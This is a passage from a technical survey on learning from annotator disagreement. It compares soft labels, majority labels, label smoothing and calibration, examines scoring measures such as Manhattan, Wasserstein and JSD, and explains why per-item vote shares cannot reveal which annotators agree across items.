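The two methods predicted about equally well but also ended with different parameters. After training on single votes, small changes to the parameters raised the loss less than after training on soft labels. Researchers call such a solution "flatter" and often associate it with better performance on new data. Multipass gave equally flat solutions, although it draws nothing at random once training has started. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh therefore attribute the effect to the hard labels rather than to randomness. The flatter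 networks were somewhat better at recognising images from outside the ten categories, but this part of the study is descriptive.

In the last row of the table, the researchers shuffled the soft labels among the images before drawing votes from them. This kept the same amount of disagreement in the dataset but attached it to the wrong images. Accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, and cross-entropy was 2.30, the score a model would get by giving every category a probability of 10%. This shows that soft labels have to match their images, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the disagreement pattern, because shuffling can also give a picture of a frog the votes for a truck. A network trained on shuffled hard labels would fail as well. A more informative control would shuffle soft labels only among images of the same category, which would keep the main label correct and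 scramble only the pattern of disagreement.

### What soft labels gain over hard ones

When they published CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on its 10,000 images, using either soft labels or the official hard ones. On 50,000 other CIFAR-10 images, soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5%. On a harder set, which included zebras labeled "horse" and gazelles labeled "deer", accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Cross-entropy improved much more, falling 29% on the CIFAR-10 images and 38% on the harder set. Networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

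Later work has also found that soft labels improve accuracy little or not at all, but improve the predicted probabilities more. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* compared soft and majority labels on three datasets: ChaosNLI, with 100 judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another; POPQUORN, the politeness dataset; and 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H, chosen to include many contested ones. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers trained only a small classifier on fixed numerical representations of the texts and images, taken from existing models. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

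| Dataset | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | KL, hard | KL, soft | Change in KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, contested subset | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 | −32% |
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 | −13% |
| POPQUORN | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 | −16% |

Accuracy rose on ChaosNLI and was unchanged, within the variation between runs, on the other two datasets. The KL divergence fell on all three, by about 20% on average. The average reduction of 32% given in the paper's abstract is for the images alone. The 119% rise in entropy correlation mentioned earlier was on ChaosNLI, where the correlation went from 0.13 to only 0.28, so the predictions remained poor at showing which items divide people.

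Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, with 14 training methods and six datasets. The tasks ranged from spotting hate speech to sorting requests for legal help into 33 areas of law, for which practising lawyers supplied the labels. The researchers used two language models with about 100 million parameters and one with 8 billion, and scored each with six measures, some based on the majority label and some on the full distribution.

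Soft labels and repeated labelling each beat majority labels in 68 of the 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Eight of the ten combinations in which soft labels did not beat majority labels used measures based on the majority label, which naturally favour a model trained on that label.

More complicated methods rarely improved on soft labels or repeated labelling. Kurniawan and colleagues tried giving more weight to items labelled by people who tend to agree with the majority, predicting each annotator's labels separately and then averaging them, and training directly on the measure used for scoring. Soft labels or repeated labelling were still among the best methods in about 90% of combinations. Because the study scored pooled predictions, it doesn't show how well each method would predict a particular person's label.

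Repeated labelling and soft labels usually performed about equally well. Soft labels did better on a small Arabic dataset about misogyny, where results varied widely for every method. With the 8-billion-parameter model, repeated labelling did better on ChaosNLI and on a hate speech dataset. Training for longer on soft labels didn't close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from the flexibility of training on one vote at a time.

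Every item in these datasets has the same number of votes, so the two losses have the same minimum and the separate rows cannot have supplied extra information. The difference must come from how training proceeds. Learning rate is one possible cause, since the researchers used default settings for the large model instead of tuning them for each method. Repeated labelling also makes the ChaosNLI training data 100 times larger. Multipass would avoid this increase, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested it only on photographs.

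### A more accurate target or just a softer one

These gains have two main explanations. Soft labels may be a more accurate target because they reflect how people divide on each item. They may also help simply by discouraging extreme predictions, which is a form of regularisation, meaning it stops the model from fitting its training data too closely. If regularisation explains all of the gains, paying for extra votes is a waste of money, since label smoothing has a similar effect without them.

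*Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues that the benefits of soft labels are not "incidental regularization effects" but follow from training on a correct target. Its experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because they compare soft labels only with majority labels. The models trained on majority labels began to overfit earlier, but this would be expected under either explanation.

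Some of the benefit of soft labels may come from new votes correcting wrong labels, which would help even if the labels were hard. Peterson and colleagues compared soft labels from new votes with hard labels from the original dataset, so their comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of using soft labels.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of correcting labels from the effect of using soft ones. They asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9 on images of digits, with about six people per image. Some images were handwritten digits, and others were ambiguous digits that a model had generated by blending two numerals. The ambiguous digits came with label probabilities from another model. The researchers trained small networks on the original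 labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. Comparing the original labels with the new majority labels measures the effect of correction, and comparing the new majority labels with the soft labels measures what the distribution adds.

On the handwritten digits, corrected labels changed accuracy by −0.9 to +1.7 percentage points, depending on the network and on whether the annotators had agreed. Soft labels added another 0.9 to 4.9 points. On the generated digits that annotators agreed on, correction alone added 9 to 15 points, because people often saw a different digit from the one the generating process had assigned. Soft labels added 4 to 7 points across all the generated images. The test sets contain only 457 handwritten and 373 generated images, so a few points on the contested ones amount to a handful of images.

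The predicted probabilities improved more clearly than accuracy did. For the strongest network, replacing new majority labels with soft ones cut the KL divergence on contested images from 1.66 to 0.67 for handwritten digits and from 0.91 to 0.48 for generated images. The divergence barely changed on images with unanimous votes. Correcting labels therefore explains some of the gains in accuracy, but not the closer match to human disagreement.

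Pavlovic and colleagues describe human soft labels as a regulariser, mainly because training gave more consistent results from run to run. They didn't compare these labels with smoothed majority labels, so they didn't test the regularisation account. One of their results counts against it, because softness alone didn't help when the probabilities were wrong. Networks trained on soft, model-made probabilities for the generated digits had a KL divergence of 1.61 on contested images, worse than the 0.91 for hard labels from people. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softness, because the model-made labels also favoured a different digit for about a third of these images.

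The CIFAR-10H table offers a more direct test because it includes label smoothing and mixup, which soften the target without using vote shares. Replacing majority labels with soft labels lowered the cross-entropy from 0.728 to 0.510. Label smoothing achieved nearly half of that reduction and mixup about 80%, with higher accuracy as well. Most of the improvement in cross-entropy therefore didn't require knowing how people had voted. However, label smoothing and mixup lowered the entropy correlation from 0.29 with majority labels to 0.21 and 0.25, respectively, while soft labels raised it to 0.39. Softening every label by the same rule makes a model less confident in general, but gives it no information about which images people disagree on.

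Peterson and colleagues ran a version of the more informative control suggested above, giving every image in a category the same soft label, the average of the human votes for that category. A network could learn from this that people confuse cats with dogs more often than with trucks, but not which cats they found hard to recognise. For a VGG network, the cross-entropy against human votes was 0.54 with hard labels, 0.42 with category averages and 0.34 with each image's own soft label. The votes on individual images therefore helped the network predict human disagreement.

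Individual soft labels made less difference on newly collected photographs, where Peterson and colleagues scored predictions against a single correct label. VGG's cross-entropy was 0.62 with hard labels, 0.51 with category averages and 0.49 with individual soft labels. PyramidNet, another network, did better with category averages than with individual soft labels (0.32 against 0.35). Peterson and colleagues concluded that the benefits come from imitating human uncertainty and not just from softness. Their figures support this for predicting people's votes, but much less clearly for recognising new images.

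*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, based on 9,553 Instagram comments that annotators had judged to be cyberbullying. Five people rated the severity of each comment, and the target was the share of votes for mild, moderate and severe. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments.

The researchers began with a model trained on majority labels and tried to correct its probabilities without retraining. They first tried temperature scaling, which divides all the model's scores by one number to make every prediction less extreme. They then tried a more flexible 12-parameter map from the model's probabilities to corrected ones, fitting it first to majority labels and then to vote shares. Finally, they trained a model on the vote shares and applied the map to that model too. The table uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared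 differences between predicted and actual shares. Even a perfect model couldn't reach zero, because five votes are only a sample of what annotators think.

| Method | Brier score | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Training on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling added | 0.182 | 50% |
| Map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
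| Training on vote shares, plus the map | 0.137 | 70% |
| Best possible score with five votes | 0.069 | 100% |

Correcting overconfidence using only majority labels accounted for more than four-fifths of the improvement from 0.294 to 0.137. Retraining on vote shares contributed only 0.007, but did so consistently across training runs. The balance depends on the data, with temperature scaling achieving 63% of the possible improvement on a dataset about irony but only 27% on one about abuse of chatbots.

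Bisharat and colleagues also trained models on artificially softened majority labels. Ordinary label smoothing hardly helped, with a Brier score of 0.271 before any calibration. SORD, which gives more probability to neighbouring levels of severity than to distant ones, scored 0.167, close to the 0.155 for training on real vote shares. Both methods also raised the F1 score slightly, from 0.685 with majority labels to 0.695 with SORD and 0.696 with vote shares. Softening labels to reflect the order of the scale can therefore provide most of the average benefit of training on the votes.

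Training on vote shares gave better scores than training on majority labels for every pattern of votes, including the rare unanimous comments. The models still did worst on unanimous comments, with Brier scores above 0.3, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 on comments where the vote split three to two. A model trained mostly on divided votes seldom predicts near-certainty, even when all the annotators agree.

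These results support both explanations, but for different uses. If the aim is a lower average loss or slightly higher accuracy, regularisation provides most of the gain, and a model builder should try calibration and a well-chosen softened label before paying for more votes. To predict which items people will disagree on, the model needs votes on individual items. Temperature scaling can't supply that information. With two labels, it makes every prediction less confident but leaves the items in the same order of certainty. Training on soft labels does improve the ordering, but correlations of 0.28 on ChaosNLI and 0.39 on CIFAR-10H are too weak to identify contested items reliably. Bisharat and colleagues likewise report that model confidence did not track human disagreement on the comments they studied.

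Calibration needs very few votes per comment. When Bisharat and colleagues fitted the 12-parameter map with one vote per comment, it scored 0.146, almost as well as with all five. A single vote gives the right loss on average, and a map with 12 parameters can't memorise thousands of votes the way a large network can.

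## Scoring predictions against human distributions

The usual score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of items on which its most probable label matches the majority vote. If 60% of annotators call a comment offensive, a predicted probability of 0.51 or 1.0 counts as correct and 0.49 counts as wrong, although 0.49 is much closer to the vote share than 1.0 is. The majority label is also unstable, since a panel of five annotators drawn from a pool split 60/40 will favor the pool's minority label 32% of the time.

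One remedy is to make errors on contested items count less. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) adds one vote to each side and weights each error by the absolute value of the log odds. An error then has a weight of 0.34 on a 6–4 vote and 2.40 on a 10–0 vote. The weighted error rate is the total weight of the model's errors divided by the total weight of all items. On a large collection of online comments, a simple model based on word frequencies had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error rate of 1.8%, so its errors fell mostly on comments that divided people. A fine-tuned language model lowered the error rate to 4.7%, but the weighted rate stayed at 1.8%. This score suits a moderator who must either keep or remove each comment, but it still ignores the predicted probabilities.

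### Calibration when people disagree

In the ordinary sense, a model is calibrated if 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n<sub>b</sub> / N) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − confidence<sub>b</sub>|

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total.

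*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) points out that expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading when "correct" means matching the majority. Suppose annotators split seven to three on each of 100 comments and a model predicts exactly those shares. Its accuracy is 100% and its confidence 70%, so its ECE is 0.3. To reach zero, it would have to assign 100% probability to the majority label on every comment. On part of ChaosNLI, a hypothetical model that predicted the vote shares perfectly had an ECE of 0.25, which is worse than the 0.14 scored by RoBERTa, a real language model.

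Baan and colleagues compare each prediction with the distribution of human votes on the same item. They measure the difference in entropy, whether both distributions rank the labels in the same order, and the distance between them. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. It reduced the number of severe errors, but also the number of nearly perfect predictions.

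ECE can rank training methods in the opposite order from measures that use the full vote distribution. In Kohli's experiments on ChaosNLI, training on soft labels did better than training on majority labels on all four such measures, but its ECE was worse, at 0.098 against 0.036. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) also reports a higher ECE with soft labels for all three of its baseline methods.

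*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) computes ECE against labels drawn at random from each item's votes, averaging over 100 draws. In a simulated dataset with one group of items split 70/30, temperature scaling on majority labels lowered the ordinary ECE from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the vote-based ECE from 6.3% to 9.6%. On ChaosNLI, the same procedure lowered one model's vote-based ECE from 27.8% to 10.6%, while fitting the temperature to vote shares lowered it to 3.2%.

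Errors can still cancel within a bin. If everyone calls half the comments offensive and 40% of people call the other half offensive, a model that predicts 0.7 for every comment has a vote-based ECE of zero, apart from sampling error. Ordinary ECE is still the right measure for someone who wants to know how often a model will match a majority vote. Neither version shows whether the model predicts the split on a particular item.

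### Six measures on one example

Suppose ten people rate a comment, with one choosing "not offensive", three "mildly offensive" and six "very offensive". The vote shares are p = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Model A predicts (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and model B predicts (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). With q for the prediction, the common measures are:

- Cross-entropy: −Σ p<sub>k</sub> log q<sub>k</sub>, the training loss from the previous section.
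- Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD): ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where m is the average of p and q. It runs from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms.
- Manhattan distance: Σ |p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>|, which runs from 0 to 2.
- Soft Brier score: Σ (p<sub>k</sub> − q<sub>k</sub>)².
- Wasserstein distance: the least work needed to turn q into p, where moving all the probability by one step on the scale counts as 1. On an evenly spaced scale, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares.
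- Soft micro F1: 2 Σ min(p<sub>k</sub>, q<sub>k</sub>) / Σ (p<sub>k</sub> + q<sub>k</sub>), with both sums taken over all items and labels.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy (natural logs) | 0.99 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| JSD | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Manhattan distance | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Soft Brier score | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
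| Soft micro F1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

Both models put 0.2 less probability on "very offensive" than the human distribution does. Model A moves that 0.2 to the neighbouring label and model B moves it to the opposite end of the scale, so B's Wasserstein distance is twice A's. Cross-entropy and JSD are also better for A, but only because B triples the share of the rarest label. Neither metric takes the order of the labels into account.

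When each annotator chooses one label, soft micro F1 equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance between the predicted and human distributions. Kurniawan and colleagues, who proposed the score for this use, call it soft accuracy in that case. Baan and colleagues' "total variation distance" is half the Manhattan distance, so a soft accuracy of 0.8, a Manhattan distance of 0.4 and a total variation distance of 0.2 are the same result. Soft macro F1 averages the labels' separate scores, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

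JSD can make poor predictions look good. Kurniawan and colleagues proved that 1 − JSD is never lower than soft accuracy. If the votes are evenly split and a model predicts (0.2, 0.8), its soft accuracy is 0.70 but 1 − JSD is 0.93. Some researchers, including Pandita and colleagues, report the square root of JSD, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. For model A, the distance is 0.18 and JSD is 0.03, so readers need to check which one a paper uses.

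Kurniawan and colleagues also tested which measures match expert judgement. Eighteen lawyers compared pairs of predictions about the areas of law relevant to a request for help, and the researchers turned their choices into a score for each training method. For methods using RoBERTa, these scores correlated at 0.80 with soft micro F1, 0.67 with the JSD-based score and 0.34 with entropy correlation, but ordinary micro F1 reached 0.79, so the soft version added almost nothing. For methods using a larger model, the JSD-based score did best at 0.54, but no correlation was statistically significant. The lawyers judged which prediction was more accurate, not which better matched the spread of opinion, so this is weak evidence for choosing a measure of disagreement.

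### Why LeWiDi-2025 dropped cross-entropy

Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) is a series of competitions in which teams predict annotators' disagreement on shared datasets. Earlier editions scored predicted distributions with cross-entropy. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) replaced it with Manhattan and Wasserstein distances. They cite Rizzi, Leonardelli and others (2024), who reported in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit binary labels better.

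Cross-entropy includes the entropy of the votes, so an imperfect prediction on one item can get a better (lower) score than a perfect prediction on another. A perfect prediction on an evenly split item has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while a prediction of only 0.6 for a label that everyone chose scores 0.51. KL divergence leaves that entropy out, but it can penalize errors of the same size differently. If the vote share is 0.7, predictions of 0.5 and 0.9 are equally far from it, yet their KL divergences are 0.08 and 0.15. If a model gives zero probability to a label with even one vote, both measures become infinite for that item, and so does the average over the test set.

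Unlike the Manhattan distance, cross-entropy and the soft Brier score are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by predicting the true share in the pool. This matters when there are few votes. The distance that Baan and colleagues describe as proper has this property only when it compares predictions with the pool's exact distribution, not with a sample of votes.

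Suppose 90% of a pool of annotators would call a comment offensive, and five of them vote. Predicting 0.9 gives an expected Manhattan distance of 0.24, while predicting 1.0 gives 0.20, because all five vote "offensive" 59% of the time. The Manhattan distance therefore favors the overconfident prediction here. This matters in practice because LeWiDi's irony dataset has about five votes per item. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) sensibly reports cross-entropy, Manhattan distance and the soft Brier score together.

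### Matching the measure to the labels

With two labels, the Manhattan distance, the Wasserstein distance and soft accuracy all depend only on the gap between the predicted and actual shares, so they rank models identically. The soft Brier score is the safer choice with few votes per item. It also works for three or more unordered labels, though soft accuracy is easier to explain and can be reported alongside it. Leonardelli and colleagues note that Rizzi and others found that every measure they analysed is limited in how fairly it compares models on multi-class tasks. For example, none of them counts confusing a cat with a dog as a smaller error than confusing it with a truck, unless someone supplies distances between the labels.

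When annotators can choose several labels, LeWiDi-2025 treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and averages the Manhattan distances. If half the annotators tick "entailment", half tick "neutral" and nobody ticks "contradiction", the shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0). A prediction of (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) has distances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.33. Adding 30 labels that nobody chose, all correctly predicted as zero, lowers the average to 0.03. Soft micro F1 stays at 0.78 because correct zeros add nothing to its sums. This makes it the better measure when there are many labels and most don't apply. On Kurniawan and colleagues' legal data, with 33 labels, RoBERTa trained on majority labels had a JSD-based score of 0.985 but a soft micro F1 of 0.645.

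For ordinal scales, LeWiDi-2025 uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for label order but can hide a serious failure, for example when half the annotators answer 1 and half answer 5 on a five-point scale.

| Prediction | Wasserstein | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone answers 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Half answer 2, half answer 4 | 1 | 2 |
| A fifth choose each answer | 0.8 | 1.2 |

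Suppose half the annotators answer 1 and half answer 5 on a five-point scale. A prediction that everyone answers 3 describes a neutral consensus that doesn't exist, while a prediction that everyone answers 1 gets half the annotators exactly right. The Wasserstein distance is 2 for both, as it is for any prediction that everyone gives the same answer. The Manhattan distance separates the two, but it scores a prediction split evenly between 2 and 4 the same as the false consensus, even though the split prediction shows two opposing camps and puts each only one step from its true position. An even spread across the scale has a lower Wasserstein distance than all three predictions without showing any camps. It is therefore worth reporting both distances and looking at the predicted distributions for the most divided items.

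The largest possible Wasserstein distance depends on the range of the rating scale. It is 5 for LeWiDi's sarcasm ratings, which run from 1 to 6, and 10 for its paraphrase ratings, which run from −5 to 5. Dividing each distance by the range makes scores on the two datasets easier to compare.

### Setting a ceiling

A Manhattan distance of 0.3 is hard to judge without knowing how far apart the label distributions of two groups of people from the same pool would be. The most direct way to find out is to collect a second set of votes. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), which introduced ChaosNLI, used 100 new annotators per item to relabel 200 items from each of the dataset's three parts. The JSD and KL divergence between the two sets of votes were far below 0.1, while the models' predictions were much further from the human distributions.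 *Lost in Inference* (2024) found a similar gap for newer language models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

Without a second round of annotation, a researcher can randomly divide each item's annotators into two halves, score one half's vote shares against the other's, and average over many random splits. This shows how well one sample of people predicts another, but a model can do better because its predictions needn't contain sampling error. If 60% of a pool would call a comment offensive, the vote shares of two groups of five annotators will differ by an average Manhattan distance of 0.48. A model that predicts exactly 0.6 will be an average of 0.33 from either group's shares and 0.24 from the shares of all ten votes. With the soft Brier score, a researcher can correct for this by dividing the split-half score by two to get a perfect model's expected score against one half of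 the votes, or by four to get its expected score against all of them.

The votes that set the ceiling should also be separate from those used for scoring. Baan and colleagues drew 20 of ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item and compared them with all 100, so the sample was partly compared with itself. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) builds the ceiling from one half of the annotators and scores the classifier on the other. If the classifier beats the ceiling by more than the margin of error, this is treated as a warning of leaked test votes, a badly estimated ceiling or mismatched procedures, rather than as superhuman performance.

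When the measure is a correlation, researchers can correct for the smaller size of the halves with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) applied it to ratings of how safe places look in photographs. The average r was 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of ratings. The highest correlation to expect from a model is the square root of the reliability, 0.72, although the paper gives 0.737. The paper's model reached 0.262, a little over a third of either figure.

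### Equal scores, different groups

Suppose the annotator pool is half group A and half group B, and that 80% of A but 20% of B would call each comment offensive. The pooled share is then 0.5. One model predicts 0.8 for every comment and another predicts 0.2. Both have a Manhattan distance of 0.6, a cross-entropy of 0.92 and a soft accuracy of 0.7, and they tie on JSD, the soft Brier score and the Wasserstein distance. Yet the first model predicts group A perfectly and is wrong about group B by 60 percentage points, while the second does the reverse. A model that predicts 0.5 gets a perfect score on all the distances but is wrong about both groups by 30 points.

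Measures that compare predictions only with pooled vote shares cannot separate the first two models. LeWiDi-2025's second task instead scores predictions for each annotator. For unordered labels, the score is the share of annotators' labels that a system gets wrong. For ordinal scales, it is the average gap between the predicted and actual answers, divided by the range of the scale. Averaging these errors within each group would show which groups a model predicts well, but this requires annotator identifiers and a record of each person's group.

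## What a per-item distribution cannot represent

A model that predicts every vote share exactly still doesn't show which annotators agree with each other across items. In *Voices in a Crowd*, Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024) object to soft labels for this reason. They argue that a per-item distribution merges everyone who dissents on an item into a single minority, so it can express no more perspectives, or "voices", than there are labels. In a yes-or-no task, that limit would be two, however diverse the annotators are.

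Vitsakis and colleagues are mainly concerned with "inter-minority voices", their term for minorities that consistently disagree with each other as well as with the majority. Highly educated Republicans might form such a group in a pool where most people are neither highly educated nor Republican. The researchers also searched for these groups by clustering annotators' behaviour, an experiment covered later.

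A model might predict that 40% of annotators will call a comment toxic and 60% will not. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) objects that this doesn't show who disagrees or why, which is usually what the designer of a classifier needs to know. That point is narrower than the claim it has been cited for, that soft labels merge minorities. The paper doesn't say that the number of labels limits the number of perspectives.

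### More than two perspectives

The limit holds on a single yes-or-no item, but it applies to annotator-level labels too. If ten people judge one comment, identifiers show who gave each answer but don't divide either side any further. Three groups can't all oppose one another on such an item, since two of them must give the same answer. Minorities that conflict with each other and with the majority only become visible across several items.

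Suppose two pools of annotators judge the same three comments. The table shows which comments each part of the pool calls offensive.

| Share of the pool | First pool | Second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | none |
| 20% | comments 1 and 2 | all three |
| 20% | comments 2 and 3 | comment 2 only |
| Vote shares for "offensive" | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 |

In the first pool, each minority accepts a comment that the other finds offensive. In the second, one minority is stricter than the other. A website could satisfy everyone in the second pool by letting users choose how strict their filter is, but a strictness setting would not work for the first pool. Both pools have the same soft labels, so the website's operators can't tell from the labels which pool they have.

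These soft labels also show that the limit of two is wrong if taken literally. If a pool contained only two patterns of answers, held by shares w and 1 − w of its members, every vote share would be 0, w, 1 − w or 1. Shares of 0.2 and 0.4 can't both fit, so the pool must contain at least three patterns. This reasoning requires exact shares from the same people on every item, and some patterns may come from careless answers rather than perspectives. Still, soft labels can prove that more than two patterns exist, though they can't show what the patterns are or how many people hold each one.

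With N yes-or-no items, an annotator's answers form one of 2<sup>N</sup> possible patterns. The joint distribution gives the share of annotators with each pattern, and since the shares add up to 1, 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 of them are free to vary. Soft labels keep only N numbers, one marginal per item.

| Items | Numbers in the soft labels | Free numbers in the joint distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
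| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 |

With N items and K labels per item, the per-item distributions have N(K − 1) free parameters, while the joint distribution has K<sup>N</sup> − 1. A finer rating scale therefore raises the limit that Vitsakis and colleagues describe, but also leaves more of the joint distribution unknown. No real pool of annotators could cover every combination of labels, since 100 annotators can produce at most 100 of the 1,024 patterns possible on ten binary items. Their individual records still show who agreed with whom, which is information that vote shares omit.

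### Three pools with the same soft labels

Suppose three pools of annotators answer the same three items, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first pool has two equal camps, one answering 111 and the other 000. The second has four equal camps, answering 110, 101, 011 and 000. In the third, each annotator flips a coin for each item.

| | Two camps | Four camps | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share answering 111 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
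| Share answering 110, 101 or 011 (each) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Share answering 100, 010 or 001 (each) | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Share answering 000 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| **Soft label on every item** | **0.5, 0.5** | **0.5, 0.5** | **0.5, 0.5** |
| Yes to both items in any pair | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three pools produce the same dataset of soft labels. A model trained on that dataset, or a statistician analysing it, therefore cannot distinguish two opposed camps from people answering at random. More items, more votes or a better loss function would not help if the vote shares stayed the same.

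Counting how people vote on pairs of items identifies the first pool, because everyone who says yes to one item says yes to the other. It can't separate the four-camp pool from the coin-flip pool, because in both, people divide equally among yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no on every pair. The correlation between any two items is therefore zero in the four-camp pool, even though each person belongs to a camp with fixed answers. Telling these two pools apart requires looking at each person's three answers together. Everyone in the four-camp pool says yes to an even number of items, so any two answers determine the third, whereas with coin flips, two answers don't help predict the third.

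Real camps would rarely cancel out this neatly, so pairwise counts should usually show some structure. Comparing whole records also separates these pools. Two randomly chosen people in the four-camp pool agree on either one item or all three, while two coin-flippers can agree on any number.

Average agreement does not distinguish the three pools, because two random people agree on half the items in each. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of annotator agreement, uses only the vote counts on each item, and in a large pool it would be zero in all three cases. A project that checks annotation quality with alpha would therefore give two perfectly consistent camps the same score as people flipping coins.

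Even the joint distribution can't distinguish the coin-flip pool from eight equal camps with fixed answers, one for each pattern, because both produce the same records. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, describe the same problem for a single question. If 60% of people give an answer, perhaps 60% always would, or perhaps each person has a 60% chance of giving it on any occasion. One recorded answer per person can't separate these explanations, so people label some items twice in the tests in the next section.

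The pools also differ in how a policy would affect people. Suppose the items are comments, "yes" means that a comment should be removed, and a moderator removes all three. In every pool, people agree with an average of 1.5 of the three decisions. But half of the two-camp pool disagree with all three, compared with a quarter of the four-camp pool and an eighth of the coin-flippers. Soft labels give the average but not how unevenly the disagreements are spread across people.

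### What vote shares reveal about overlap

Although vote shares don't determine the joint distribution, they do limit it. Let a be the share of people who say yes to one item and b the share who say yes to another. At most (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the pool says no to at least one of the items. Everyone else says yes to both, so the overlap is at least a + b − 1. It also can't be larger than a or b. Therefore

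max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ share saying yes to both ≤ min(a, b)

Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, and some pattern of votes reaches each of them.

| Shares saying yes | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a share a of the annotators says yes to one item and a share b says yes to another. The share who say yes to both can fall anywhere in a range whose width is the smallest of a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b, which is the size of the smaller of the two minorities. If one item is unanimous, the vote shares determine the overlap exactly. If both split evenly, the people who say yes to the first item may be the same half of the pool that says yes to the second, or the opposite half. Per-item distributions therefore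 lose the most information about overlap on contested items, where people most want soft labels.

Even the narrow range for 0.9 and 0.8 is unhelpful to someone interested in minorities. One-tenth of the pool says no to the first item and one-fifth to the second. The share saying no to both can be anywhere from zero to one-tenth, so the second group may include all of the first or none of it. For any two minorities that together make up no more than the whole pool, the vote shares are compatible with any overlap from zero to the size of the smaller one. This supports Vitsakis and colleagues' concern better than their limit of two does.

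Small uncertainties also add up over many items. Suppose that 90% of people say yes to each of ten items. The same tenth might dissent every time, or a different tenth might dissent on each item, so that everyone dissents once. The share saying yes to all ten is 90% in the first case and zero in the second. A dataset where nearly every item looks settled can therefore contain a consistent minority that the per-item distributions don't reveal.

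With an added assumption, we can calculate the overlap from the vote shares. If people all rank the comments in the same order of offensiveness and differ only in how strict they are, everyone who objects to the milder comment also objects to the worse one. The overlap is then the maximum possible, which is 0.8 for shares of 0.9 and 0.8. If people's answers to the two comments are independent, the overlap is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The vote shares are consistent with both assumptions, so we can't tell from them which is right.

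Wu and Xiao give an example using 3,360 people from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. Given only the share with credit-card debt and the share with a car loan, the proportion with both could be anywhere from 0 to 40.6%. Linking each person's two answers gave 28.0%. Wu and Xiao estimated 21.2% when they assumed, reasonably, that the two debts are unrelated among people who own investments and among those who don't. They got 16.1% when they used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer, to predict the debts one after the other. The same calculation applies to any two yes-or-no answers, including opinions.

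### Whether people's answers are linked

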